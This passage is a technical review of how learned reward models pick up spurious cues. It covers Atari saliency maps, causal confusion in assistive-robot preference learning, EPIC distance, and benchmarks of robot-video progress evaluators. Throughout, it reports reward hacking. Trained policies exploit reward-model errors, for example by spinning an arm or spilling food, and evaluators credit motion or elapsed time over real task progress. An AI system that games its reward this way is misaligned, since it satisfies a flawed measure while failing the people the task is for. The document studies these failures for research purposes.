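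Brown and colleagues did not train a reward model without the masks in either study, so the masks' effect is unknown. The closest experiment tested policies. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of the game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, rewarding them for moving to the right. An agent that saw only the scoreboard and timer still reached the training target, because the display changed as the agent progressed through the level. Blacking out the display raised the average reward on unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for one kind of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. Those agents received the true reward, so the gain does not show how much a mask helps a reward model.

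### Covering the screen patch by patch

Brown and colleagues made occlusion maps to see what the learned rewards depended on. An occlusion map is a type of saliency map, an image that highlights the inputs that most influence a network's output.

1. Take one observation, a stack of four frames, and record its predicted reward.
2. Cover a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in one frame with the game's background colour, and record the new prediction.
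3. Add the size of the change to the running total of every pixel under the patch.
4. Move the patch by one pixel and repeat until it has covered every part of all four frames.

An 84 by 84 pixel frame has 82 × 82 = 6,724 patch positions. For each game, Brown and colleagues mapped two observations from 15 held-out demonstrations, the one with the highest predicted reward and the one with the lowest.

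In Breakout, D-REX's reward depended mostly on the remaining bricks. The observation with the highest predicted reward had many bricks missing, and the one with the lowest had none missing. Breaking bricks does earn points, but a reward that rises with the number of gaps rewards old bricks again in every later frame, just as a displayed score would. In Pong, the ball and paddles mattered, but so did some artifacts outside the playing field, which cannot affect the match. D-REX also played Pong badly, though the map doesn't show whether the artifacts were the reason. In Q*bert, the sensitive areas lay on the stairs that the player hops across, and Brown and colleagues could not clearly interpret them. The Seaquest result was the most reassuring. The lowest prediction came one frame before a shark hit the submarine, and nearby enemies had the most influence.

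Brown and colleagues took the maps as evidence that D-REX learns meaningful features that are highly correlated with the true reward. But a spurious cue is also correlated with the true reward in the training data, so the maps cannot show whether the learned features are meaningful or spurious. Masking a small patch can also miss a cue that appears in two places or covers a large area, because the rest of the cue stays visible.

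Studies of policies give some idea of what such maps can detect. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), whose method Brown and colleagues adapted, planted "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that revealed an expert's next action. In all three games tested, the maps clearly distinguished agents trained with these hints from agents trained with random ones. Reading a map by eye is less reliable. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), enemies near the player in the game Amidar seemed more salient, but measurements found almost no relation between distance and saliency, even when the experimenters moved the enemies themselves.

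### What saliency maps reveal about a learned reward

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, applied saliency maps to reward models and checked the results with edited inputs. Their models learned to predict the true reward directly from an expert's play, which should be easier than learning from rankings.

One reward model was trained on a small grid in which an agent walks to a goal block in one of two corners and receives a reward of 1 for covering it. The model received the images before and after each move. A saliency map showed that it relied almost entirely on the second image, although the true rule needs the first one to locate the goal. The agent hides the goal block by standing on it, so Michaud and colleagues guessed that the model predicted a reward whenever no goal block was visible after the move. Tests with edited images supported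 this, as the model predicted a reward near 1 when the goal was deleted and about 0 when there were two goals and the agent stood on one of them.

This faulty rule still trained a good policy in a new grid with two goals, because the model gave a reward of about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 otherwise. The rule would fail if the grid contained an object that deleted the goals, because the policy would head for that object.

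In Atari, Michaud and colleagues blurred regions of the screen, instead of covering them, to see which ones the reward models depended on. The Breakout model depended mostly on the ball, and the Seaquest model on the score display, because the two games update the score at different times. Seaquest updates the displayed score in the same step as the reward, so the model only has to detect that the digits changed. Breakout updates it one step later, too late to help the model predict the reward. When the researchers removed the score from the screen, the Breakout model's predictions stayed the same and the Seaquest model's became much noisier.

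They then trained policies with and without the score on the screen. In both cases, the reward models had learned with the score visible. The table shows true returns.

| Game | Score on screen | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Learned as share of true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Yes | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout | No | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest | Yes | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
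| Seaquest | No | 934 | 540 | 58% |

Removing the score lowered returns even for policies trained on the true reward, so the reward model cannot have caused the whole drop. Relative to those policies, policies trained on the learned Seaquest reward did better once the score was removed, even though that reward depended on it. Policies trained on the learned Breakout reward did slightly worse, even though the reward's predictions had not changed. The table omits the spread between runs, so these differences may be chance. Even so, they are not evidence that the saliency maps predicted which reward would train a worse policy.

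Michaud and colleagues explain why this can happen. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may change the rewards very little but completely change the best policy. Multiplying every reward by ten changes every prediction but leaves the best policy the same. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where s and s′ are successive states and Φ is any bounded function, also leaves the best policy the same. The discounted sum of this term over an endless trajectory is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. If Φ were the brightness of the score display, the display would stand out on a saliency map without affecting the best policy.

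The Breakout result is no reason to leave the score visible when learning from rankings. The digits help predict the exact moment of a point only if they change at the right time. But to rank games, a model only has to give frames from better games higher rewards on average, and it can do that using the displayed total even if it is one step late.

### Early frames as a check and a constraint

Irrelevant details can also reveal where a frame came from. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*. Their method, TRAIL, uses a classifier called a discriminator to compare demonstrations with agent data, and does not learn from a ranking. But ranking every human demonstration above every rollout of a clone can also lead a reward model to learn a frame's origin instead of its quality.

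As the agent improves, its behaviour looks more like the expert's, so the discriminator has to rely more on irrelevant differences. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a red block while two other blocks lay nearby. The discriminator memorised the starting positions of the blocks in all 100 human demonstrations. When the researchers started the agent's training episodes from those same positions, the discriminator could no longer use them to distinguish the agent's episodes from the demonstrations, and a standard method performed much better.

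TRAIL uses the first 10 frames of each episode, out of 200 in an evaluation episode. Almost no work on the task has happened by then, so a discriminator that can separate expert from agent on these frames must be using something irrelevant. During training, the method repeatedly measures accuracy on equal numbers of early expert and agent frames. If D(s) is the predicted probability that frame s is the expert's, the discriminator maximises

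G(all frames) − 1[early accuracy ≥ ½] × G(early frames),

where G is the sum of log D(s) over expert frames and log(1 − D(s)) over agent frames, and the bracketed term is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For example, a discriminator that recognises 90% of the expert's early frames and 80% of the agent's has an accuracy of 85%. Training then pushes it to get these frames wrong until its accuracy falls below 50%, when the penalty switches off.

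The table gives approximate rewards, out of a maximum of 200, for TRAIL and for an otherwise identical baseline without this constraint. Image distortion means randomly altering images during training, for example by cropping them, rotating them or changing their brightness.

| Task | Image distortion | Baseline | TRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | Yes | 165 | 155 |
| Lift a block | No | 115 | 165 |
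| Lift with two extra blocks | Yes | 30 | 180 |
| Lift with two extra blocks | No | 5 | 10 |

With extra blocks present, the constraint made a large difference only when combined with image distortion. Żołna and colleagues also tested the discriminators on 25 new demonstrations. The baseline scored the training demonstrations near 1 but classified the new ones as the agent's work, whereas TRAIL scored both sets about equally.

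Using 1 to 20 early frames worked well on the two tasks tested, and performance gradually declined with more than 20. Later frames contain real progress, which the constraint would teach the discriminator to ignore.

An auditor could adapt the check to a ranking by giving a cue-only ranker the first few frames of each trajectory. High accuracy would suggest a cue such as lighting, background or the initial layout. But early frames may legitimately predict quality if some starting layouts are harder than others. In a noise ranking, random actions begin at the first step, so the ranker may instead detect jerky motion, which is itself a possible cue. The check cannot find cues that appear only later, such as a rising score.

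### Newer reward models for images and robots

Larger models have not removed the problem. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, edited 40 facial attributes one at a time in 100 photographs. In four of five reward models trained on human preferences, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score, from 0.49 to 0.68. The bias probably began in the human rankings used for training. In a study with 47 participants, people tended to rank faces they found more attractive as better images, even when both were real photographs. An automatic rule would avoid this human bias but could introduce others.

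A reward model can also ignore the image entirely. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) trained reward models on images and text, then trained versions on the text alone, the image counterpart of the hypothesis-only test. The text-only versions were about as accurate as the full models on data like the training data, but their shortcuts failed on other data.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested Robometer, a reward model that estimates from eight video frames whether a robot has followed an instruction. They told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer and trained its policy on Robometer's output. The success rate rose 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer and failing the task rose 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's own measure of completion raised the success rate 13.9 points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures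 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

Before this training, Robometer scored a random success higher than a random failure 85% of the time. When the failure was a wrong-drawer attempt, this fell to 54%, barely better than chance. Wrong-drawer attempts made up only about 17% of failures, so the overall figure mostly reflected easier comparisons with attempts that achieved little.

Luo and colleagues then edited the video before scoring it, putting every object the instruction did not name back in its starting position. Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, so the extra reward had come from the movement of the wrong drawer.

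## Assistive robots: accurate reward models and failed policies

Even a reward model that orders well over 90% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with Robometer's 85%, can train a policy that fails. Tien, He and colleagues found this in *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), the first version of the feeding-robot paper that Tien and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2023.

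The three main tasks are simulated. In Reacher, an arm with two joints moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoon with small balls of food to a person's mouth. In Itch Scratching, the robot arm repeatedly scratches a given spot on a person's arm with a tool. The last two come from Assistive Gym, a simulator for robots that give physical care. According to *PrefCLM* (2024), the Feeding reward increases when food reaches the mouth and decreases for distance from the mouth, fast movement, force on the person, spilled food, and food that enters the mouth too quickly.

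### Correct labels on noisy trajectories

Tien and colleagues first trained an expert policy on the true reward. They then replaced a fraction ε of its actions with random ones, varying ε from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. They ranked the resulting trajectories by true return, whereas D-REX would have ranked them by ε. The labels in the main experiment are therefore correct, so labeling errors cannot explain any spurious cue the reward model learned.

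The largest dataset has 324 trajectories, which form 52,326 pairs. Two smaller ones have 7,140 and 780 pairs. The test set has 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories. If those 60 covered the six noise levels evenly, 1,500 of the test pairs compared different levels. A model could order most of those 1,500 by distinguishing smooth movement from flailing.

The reward model was a network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. Its inputs were numbers such as positions, joint angles and forces, with 13 inputs for Reacher, 40 for Feeding and 42 for Itch Scratching. For each task, the researchers trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, each for a million steps. The table gives averages over three training runs with the largest dataset.

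| Task | Test pairs ordered correctly | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward | Learned return, trained on learned reward | Learned return, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The last two columns show that, in every task, the learned reward gave the worse policy a higher return than the better one. Reinforcement learning had found behaviour that the reward model scored highly, so the fault was in the reward model.

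The same comparison can also show that the reward model was not the main problem. On HalfCheetah with the largest dataset, the policy trained on the learned reward also did badly, succeeding 33% of the time, against 86% for the comparison policy. But its return under the learned reward was only 191, against 816 for the comparison policy, so the main failure was in the policy training. Tien and colleagues think HalfCheetah's true reward is easier to learn because it depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the model's inputs.

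More data helped in some tasks. In Feeding, increasing the data from 780 to 52,326 pairs raised test accuracy from 89% to 98% and success from 6% to 60%. In Reacher, accuracy rose from 94% to 97% and success from 4% to 10%, but the average true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. The policy trained on the true reward scored −5.6.

### How each reward went wrong

To find the causes, Tien and colleagues used gradient saliency, a method taken from Michaud and colleagues that measures how much the learned reward changes when one input changes slightly. They calculated this at every time step and also recorded how widely each input varied, since an input with a small gradient can still matter if a policy can change it a lot.

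This happened in Reacher. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and a penalty for using force, but the learned reward also rose slightly with joint speed. The trained robot folded its arm and spun very fast, although the reward model correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach when the arm was not spinning. As a hypothetical example, suppose the learned reward adds 0.01 for each unit of speed. If the arm never exceeds 5 units in the training data, the bonus is at most 0.05 per step and rarely changes which trajectory ranks higher. A policy that spins the arm at 200 units would get a bonus of 2 per step.

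In Feeding, the learned reward used the signed difference between spoon and mouth. Let x be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, negative when the spoon is behind it. Leaving out the other terms, the true reward is −|x| and the learned reward is roughly −x, so the two match until the spoon reaches the mouth. At x = −20, with the spoon behind the head, the true reward is −20 but the learned reward is +20, higher than the 0 it gives for a spoon at the mouth. Saliency showed the error clearly, because the gradient for one component of the difference stayed nearly constant throughout the movement instead of changing sign as the spoon passed the mouth.

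In Itch Scratching, the learned reward gave too much weight to the commands for the last two joints. The robot kept the tool near the itch while turning the last section of its arm in circles. A scratch counts only if the tool is within a set radius of the target, has moved a minimum distance since the last contact, and does not press too hard. The reward model's gradients stayed roughly constant over time, so it had learned a few simple trends instead of this combination of conditions.

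More data, a larger network, correct labels and the removal of irrelevant inputs all failed to fix Itch Scratching. Performance rose sharply only when the researchers added an input that recorded whether a scratch had just occurred. This shows where the difficulty lies, but the remedy is limited because a designer who can compute that input has already written the hardest part of the reward by hand.

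### Removing inputs, hiding them and adding wrong labels

Tien and colleagues call an input a distractor if it has no effect on the true reward. Joint speeds are distractors in the Reacher task. Removing all the distractors from Reacher greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost linearly as the researchers added them back.

Removing distractors did not help in Feeding because the model was misusing a relevant input, the difference between spoon and mouth. The true reward depends on this difference, so the input was kept, and the model could still use its sign. The test may also have removed a useful input, since the paper lists the spoon's current position as a distractor but includes it in the formula for the true reward.

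Hiding relevant inputs from the reward model did more damage. The default inputs for the Feeding task omit some of what the true reward measures, including how much food has reached the mouth or fallen on the floor. A policy trained on the true reward could still learn to feed the person from these inputs, but when the reward model was limited to them, the robot learned to bring the spoon close to the mouth and spill the food. The Atari mask over the submarine's oxygen meter carries the same risk.

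To test label noise, the researchers sampled each label from the Bradley–Terry probability given by the true returns, so errors fell mostly on pairs of similar quality. Only 2.7% of the labels in the medium dataset and 2.9% in the large one were wrong, but the policies got worse, and the large dataset gave worse policies than the medium one. A reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy produced a worse policy than one trained on less data with 98.5% accuracy.

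The effect remains unexplained. The first version of the paper suggests that the larger dataset had a higher share of wrong labels, but the later counts show almost no difference in that share. Wrong labels and distractors together did more harm than either alone. T-REX had worked on Hopper with about 15% of pairs in the wrong order, so a reward model's tolerance for errors on one task is a poor predictor of its tolerance on another.

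Larger networks gave mixed results. Only Feeding with the largest dataset improved steadily as the network grew. On the smallest datasets, larger networks did worse. Validation accuracy mostly agreed with policy performance in this test, so it can be a good guide, but it is impossible to tell from the accuracy figure alone when it is.

### EPIC distance

If accuracy can mislead, comparing the learned reward directly with the true reward might be more reliable. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) proposed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which compares two reward functions without training a policy and ignores differences that cannot change which policy is best.

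One such difference is an added term of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), known as shaping. EPIC removes it by replacing each reward R with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is

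√((1 − ρ)/2).

It is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.707 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. Multiplying a reward by ten does not change it, because correlation does not depend on scale.

Tien and colleagues measured the distance from each learned reward to the true reward on two sets of transitions, one from the trajectories used for reward learning and the other from policy training.

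| Reward model | Distance on reward-learning data | Distance on policy-training data |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Correct labels (Feeding) | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Some wrong labels (Feeding) | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| All relevant inputs (Feeding) | 0.165 | 0.309 |
| Some relevant inputs hidden (Feeding) | 0.684 | 0.699 |

The larger network looked slightly better than the smaller one on the reward-learning data but clearly worse on the policy-training data. Its distance of 0.707 on the policy-training data means that its reward was essentially uncorrelated with the true reward. The ranking also reversed for wrong labels, but this evidence is weaker because the distances in those two rows correspond to correlations between 0.95 and 0.97 and are averages over three runs. The ranking did not reverse for hidden inputs, because the reward model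 that lacked them was far from the true reward on both sets.

Gleave and colleagues had described the condition behind these reversals. They proved that a small EPIC distance limits how much return a policy loses by optimising the wrong reward. The limit contains a factor K. For every transition, K times its coverage probability must be at least the probability that the best policy under either reward makes that transition. If the best policy under the learned reward spins the arm and the coverage data contain no spinning, no finite K is large enough and the guarantee does not apply.

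Gleave and colleagues also built a reward, "Mirage", to exploit this gap. It matches the true reward in a simple maze except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on data from a random policy and 0.00005 on data from an expert, but 0.397 on a mixture of the two, which reached the spot more often. They therefore recommend such mixtures. Tien and colleagues' reward-learning data also mixed expert and random actions, but still gave misleading distances.

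Measuring EPIC on the trained policy's own states would catch more errors, but it would require a trained policy, and the method's main convenience is not needing one. Gleave and colleagues did find that low EPIC distances went with high returns for four learned rewards in the maze, including one that was learned from preferences and trained a near-expert policy.

Two later papers criticise EPIC on other grounds. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that the averaging step evaluates a learned reward on transitions unlike its training data, where its values are unreliable. *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure of EPIC's type is "sound", so, roughly, a small distance does not guarantee a small loss relative to the range of achievable returns.

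### Attempts to keep the policy on familiar ground

Tien and colleagues also measured how far policies moved away from the reward-learning data. They trained a classifier to tell apart state–action pairs in that data from pairs produced during policy training, and used its output to estimate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. In Feeding, the estimate was 4.7 with all relevant inputs and 45.7 with some of them hidden.

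An obvious remedy is to penalize the policy for leaving familiar states. The researchers subtracted λ times the classifier's estimate from the learned reward, with λ set to 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10. No setting helped, and performance got worse. They had trained the classifier in advance and did not update it, so the policy could learn to exploit its errors, in addition to those of the reward model, by reaching unfamiliar states that the classifier mistook for familiar ones. A classifier retrained along with the policy might work better, but they did not test one.

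Adding new comparisons did not solve the problem either. In each round of another experiment, the researchers sampled ten trajectories from the latest policy, labelled them against each other and against the old data, and continued training both the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward model's test error was very low, but the policy was still poor. This is surprising, since the new pairs should have included the bad behaviour. There may have been too few new pairs relative to the original data, but the experiment does not show whether this was the cause.

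The noise used to make the trajectories was another possible cause of the failures. On Reacher, the researchers compared noisy trajectories with trajectories from training checkpoints, as used in T-REX, and the noisy ones gave equal or better results. This comparison covers only one task, but it gives no reason to think that checkpoints would have prevented the failures.

### Later evidence

The study used simulators, small networks and three training runs per result, and its main table doesn't show how much results varied between runs. Later studies have found similar failures in other settings, although some of them introduced the cue deliberately.

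*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* used simulated scenes with two cubes, in which the robot should handle the larger one. For each task, the larger cube always had the same colour during training. A standard reward model for picking up the cube ordered 98% of pairs correctly with those colours and 54% after the researchers swapped them. With images as input, accuracy on a pulling task fell from 100% to 5%, so the model was relying almost entirely on colour. With the ordinary state inputs, accuracy on a pushing task was still 99% after the swap. The paper's remedy is to collect a written reason with each preference.

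*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* tests a subtler cue in a small grid world. The agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. In trajectories that go straight to the goal and stop there, still water predicts success, although the water would settle wherever the agent stopped. In a version with lava, policies trained on a standard learned reward had an average return of 8.7, with a spread of 12.8 over five runs, because the reward model learned the wrong goal in some runs and not in others. Choosing the most informative trajectories to compare raised the average to 17.7 and cut the spread to 2.0. The paper describes its statistical evidence as not particularly strong, but the results suggest that new comparisons can help if the method selects them well.

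Learned rewards can fail on HalfCheetah too. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model and a policy together, then froze the reward model and used it to train new policies from scratch. Giving the original policy more training between rounds of comparisons improved it but made the new policies worse. The comparisons then came mostly from good trajectories, and McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model was trained on too little poor behaviour to guide an untrained policy. Tien and colleagues' noisy data covered poor behaviour well, which may be why their larger HalfCheetah datasets gave reasonable rewards.

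Language models show the same gap between accuracy and policy quality. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that policies trained on reward models with similar accuracy differed in how much they increased the learned reward at the expense of the true one. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) adds a cause unrelated to spurious cues. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything a policy currently produces, the policy learns slowly, no matter how accurately the model ranks those outputs.

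How well a reward model's accuracy predicts policy improvement also depends on the test data. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with how much the language model improved, while accuracy on examples from the policy's own training set predicted improvement much better. Malik and colleagues, who built that benchmark, found that its scores strongly predict how well a reward model picks the best of several answers. For policy training, they found that it also matters whether the reward model and the policy come from the same base model.

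## Robot videos ordered by time

Recordings of robots and people completing tasks are plentiful, but labels for how well each moment went are scarce. Researchers can create labels from time order by ranking later frames of a successful attempt above earlier ones. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) took eleven evenly spaced frames from each video and labelled them 0.0, 0.1 and so on up to 1.0. One of their models learned to predict a frame's label. Another learned to pick which of two frames was closer to the goal, with the later frame treated as the right answer.

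*TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) considers a task in which the robot receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches the goal. The best possible return from any state then depends only on how many steps remain, so ordering the states of an optimal demonstration by time also orders them by value.

Even then, a model that takes single frames as input can misjudge progress when two moments look alike. In one of their examples, a robot's hand reaches for a drawer four steps before the end and passes through the same position one step before the end, as it withdraws. A model that cannot tell the two frames apart will predict the average, 2.5 steps. If it predicts three and two steps for the frames in between, the robot will appear to move further from the goal just after reaching the drawer (2.5 to 3) and again as it withdraws its hand (2 to 2.5), although both movements are necessary.

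### Attempts in which time and success part ways

The larger problem is that a score tracking elapsed time, or the movement that usually accompanies it, keeps rising even when the attempt fails. A robot told to wipe a stain can sweep a rag across the table without removing the stain. A robot told to put a product in one basket can place it neatly in another, and a robot told to shelve books can shelve a single book and then knock the shelf over.

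Even with correct labels, a reward model can learn to track elapsed time or movement instead of the state of the task, because all three advance together in successful demonstrations. Adding failed attempts does not help if their labels are also based on time. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cup that slips from the gripper on its way to a shelf and falls back onto the table. Labels based on time give the frame after the fall more progress than the frame before it.

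Liang and colleagues built a benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, around such attempts. It contains 1,117 videos of real robots, covering 52 tasks and five kinds of robot. Learned policies controlled the robots, so the drops, misplacements and retries occurred naturally. For each task, the researchers wrote down what earns the robot credit and when it loses that credit. A model proposed events, and annotators checked them against the video and added any the model had missed. A program then converted the events into a score for the state of the task at each moment. For instance, the score drops to zero when the robot knocks over the shelf it has just filled.

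Four suites of videos separate success from its usual signs, much as contrast sets do for language data:

- **Action–Effect** compares attempts that achieve the required effect with attempts that only go through the motions.
- **Semantic/Ordered Constraint** compares correct attempts with ones that use the wrong object, destination or order.
- **Persistence/Reversal** compares achievements that last with achievements that the robot later undoes.
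- **Visibility** compares a camera view that shows the decisive evidence with one that does not.

The researchers tested 27 evaluators: 19 specialised reward models for robots, seven general-purpose vision–language models, and one model that returns probabilities over fixed answers. For each second in which the state of the task changed, they checked whether the evaluator's score moved in the same direction. Of the 17,381 changes, 1,702 were decreases.

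### A perfect score for a clock

Researchers often check progress scores with value-order correlation (VOC), which Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*. VOC measures how closely a model's scores for the frames of a video follow the order of the frames, from 1 if the two orders match to −1 if they are opposite. Ma and colleagues used a rank correlation, while Liang and colleagues used the Pearson correlation between score and elapsed time, averaged over successful attempts.

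Ma and colleagues reason that an expert's progress rises steadily, so a good model should have a high VOC on expert videos. They add that the same model should have a low VOC on poor attempts, which often contain repeated tries. A high VOC on expert videos alone is weak evidence that a model is good, because a model that only tracked elapsed time would also have one.

Liang and colleagues included this control, which ignores the video and outputs the fraction of time elapsed. The table compares it with some of the evaluators on two other measures. Kendall's τₐ is the share of pairs of attempts at the same task whose final scores are in the right order, minus the share in the wrong order. Falling F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of predicted falls that are real and R is the share of real falls that the evaluator predicts.

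| Evaluator | VOC | τₐ, final scores | Falling F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time only | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 |
| RynnValue-8B | 0.522 | 0.390 | 0.236 |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.252 |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.272 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (general-purpose) | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 |

The clock scores higher on VOC than every evaluator. However, it gives every finished video the same final score, so its τₐ is zero, and the scores it assigns never fall during a video.

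RoboReward-4B, which grades an attempt from 1 to 5, has one of the highest VOCs among the specialised evaluators and the lowest falling F1. It predicted only 4.4% of the falls. Five grades are too coarse to register most changes, so this does not prove that the model tracks elapsed time. Its grade stayed the same on 73% of the changes, and it also missed 74% of the rises. Its high VOC does not reflect this insensitivity. In 52 of the 153 pairs of specialised evaluators, the one with the higher VOC had the lower falling F1.

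Overall accuracy is no better a measure, because 90.2% of the changes are rises. A predictor that always answers "rising" would be more accurate than any of the 27 evaluators, the best of which reached 86.5%.

The TimeRewarder study used VOC on 100 unseen expert videos to check that its model measures progress rather than relying on memorised demonstrations. A high VOC is good evidence against memorisation, but it doesn't show how the model would score a failure. To test that, Liu and colleagues plotted scores for failed attempts. In one, the robot mimics opening a window without touching the handle. Two other reward models rewarded the gesture, while TimeRewarder's score rose only when the robot moved the window. This test is more relevant, but the plots cover only one chosen success and one chosen failure on each of two tasks.

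### What the scores followed instead

Liang and colleagues calculated how strongly each evaluator's scores correlated with elapsed time and with the state of the task, using 131 attempts in which that state fell at some point or never reached completion. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, scores correlated more strongly with time than with the task's state on most of these attempts. Robometer's scores did so on 75% of the attempts and GPT-6.1 Sol's on 39%.

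The preference was common but slight, with a median difference between the two correlations of at most 0.05 for every evaluator. Time and task state also remain correlated in many failed attempts, since a robot may make real progress before it fails. And a model without access to a clock can still produce a score that tracks time, for example by raising the score for each completed movement and never lowering it.

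There is some direct evidence that models give credit for movement. The researchers kept a second reference score that rises whenever the robot completes an action, whether or not the action helps. On 922 changes where this score rose but the score for the state of the task did not, three of the best general-purpose models predicted progress 9 to 10 percentage points more often than when neither score changed. Some specialised models showed no such difference, but only because they predicted progress often in both cases.

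The type of failure also mattered. General-purpose models detected dropped objects much more often than chance would predict, given their overall rate of predicting falls in progress. They barely exceeded that rate when the robot put an object in the wrong place, and when shown the whole video in order, they predicted at most 6% of these falls. Unlike a drop, which looks like a setback, a wrong placement looks like success to anyone who hasn't checked the instruction. In one example, Claude Opus 5.5's score rose to full progress when a robot released a product into the wrong basket.

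Evaluators detected lost achievements more often. Robometer predicted 55% of these losses, compared with about 15% of all changes, but RoboReward predicted none. When the shelf of books fell over, the scores from five of the nine evaluators plotted dropped to nearly zero, while two ended higher than before. These figures come from only 66 losses in seven attempts, so they are weak evidence about other kinds of reversal.

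Twenty-two videos showed no evidence of the task, usually because of where the camera was. Testing models on them is much like running a hypothesis-only test on language data. In one version of the test, the general-purpose models were given two frames labelled "before" and "after" and had to choose whether progress had risen or fallen. Six of the seven chose "risen" for 55 to 99% of the pairs. The prompt did not allow "unchanged", so the models had to guess, but most tended to guess that the later frame showed more progress. When the same models scored whole videos in order and could repeat a score, their scores stayed almost constant.

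### Final scores can still select good attempts

A model that misses setbacks can still judge how an attempt ended. Liang and colleagues tested this on 28 tasks that had both better and worse attempts. The attempt with the highest final score was the most complete one in 85% of tasks for GPT-6.1 Sol and 75% for Flora-Rewarder, compared with 44% for a random choice.

The scores also worked as a filter on the whole collection. When the researchers kept the 10% of attempts with the highest final scores, all of those selected using Robometer's scores were fully complete, as were 93% of those selected using RoboReward's, compared with 47% of a random selection. RoboReward is therefore a good filter, even though it has the lowest falling F1 of the specialised models.

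A model that detects falls well can still misjudge endings. VLAC-Cut had the highest falling F1 among the specialised single-camera models, but it gave half of the failed attempts from the first two suites a final score as high as the median for successful attempts at the same task. Flora-Rewarder did this for only 3%.

The elapsed-time control cannot distinguish one finished video from another, so elapsed time alone does not explain the good selections. The video's length in seconds still could, because if robots that fail keep trying until they run out of time, a model could select well just by preferring short videos. A ranker that uses only length would test this.

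### Shuffling the frames

Several defences try to keep a model from inferring time from its input. The simplest, Ma and colleagues' Generative Value Learning (GVL), removes chronology as a cue and needs no training. They found that a vision–language model given frames in order tends to produce scores that rise in a straight line for every video, however well the robot did. They suggest that such models have learned from ordered video that chronology is a useful cue.

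1. Take 30 frames from the video.
2. Show the model the first frame and tell it that this is the start. Without this anchor, the model often could not tell the video from its reverse, since a robot can plausibly close a drawer or open it.
3. Shuffle the frames and ask the model for a completion percentage for each one, in the shuffled order.
4. Put the scores back in chronological order.

A frame's position in the prompt no longer shows when it occurred, but its content still may, for example through the robot's posture or the number of objects it has moved. Ma and colleagues describe the task as recovering the temporal order of the frames. A model that did this perfectly would also give a failed attempt a rising score.

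RRM-Bench-1K tested GVL, which shuffles the frames, with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the underlying model. GVL predicted 42% of the falls, but only 17% of its predicted falls were real. Given ordered frames and a prompt telling it not to force the scores to rise, the same model predicted 20% of the falls, and 69% of its predicted falls were real. Falling F1 was higher with ordered frames, at 0.305 against 0.240. Shuffling may have replaced rising scores with noisy ones. The prompts also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of shuffling.

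### Rewinding the video

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model on successful demonstrations and creates examples of setbacks by playing part of each video backwards. Frame t of an original video with T frames is labeled t/T. To make a rewound example, the program keeps the video up to a random frame i, then appends the preceding k frames in reverse order, so the labels rise to i/T and then fall.

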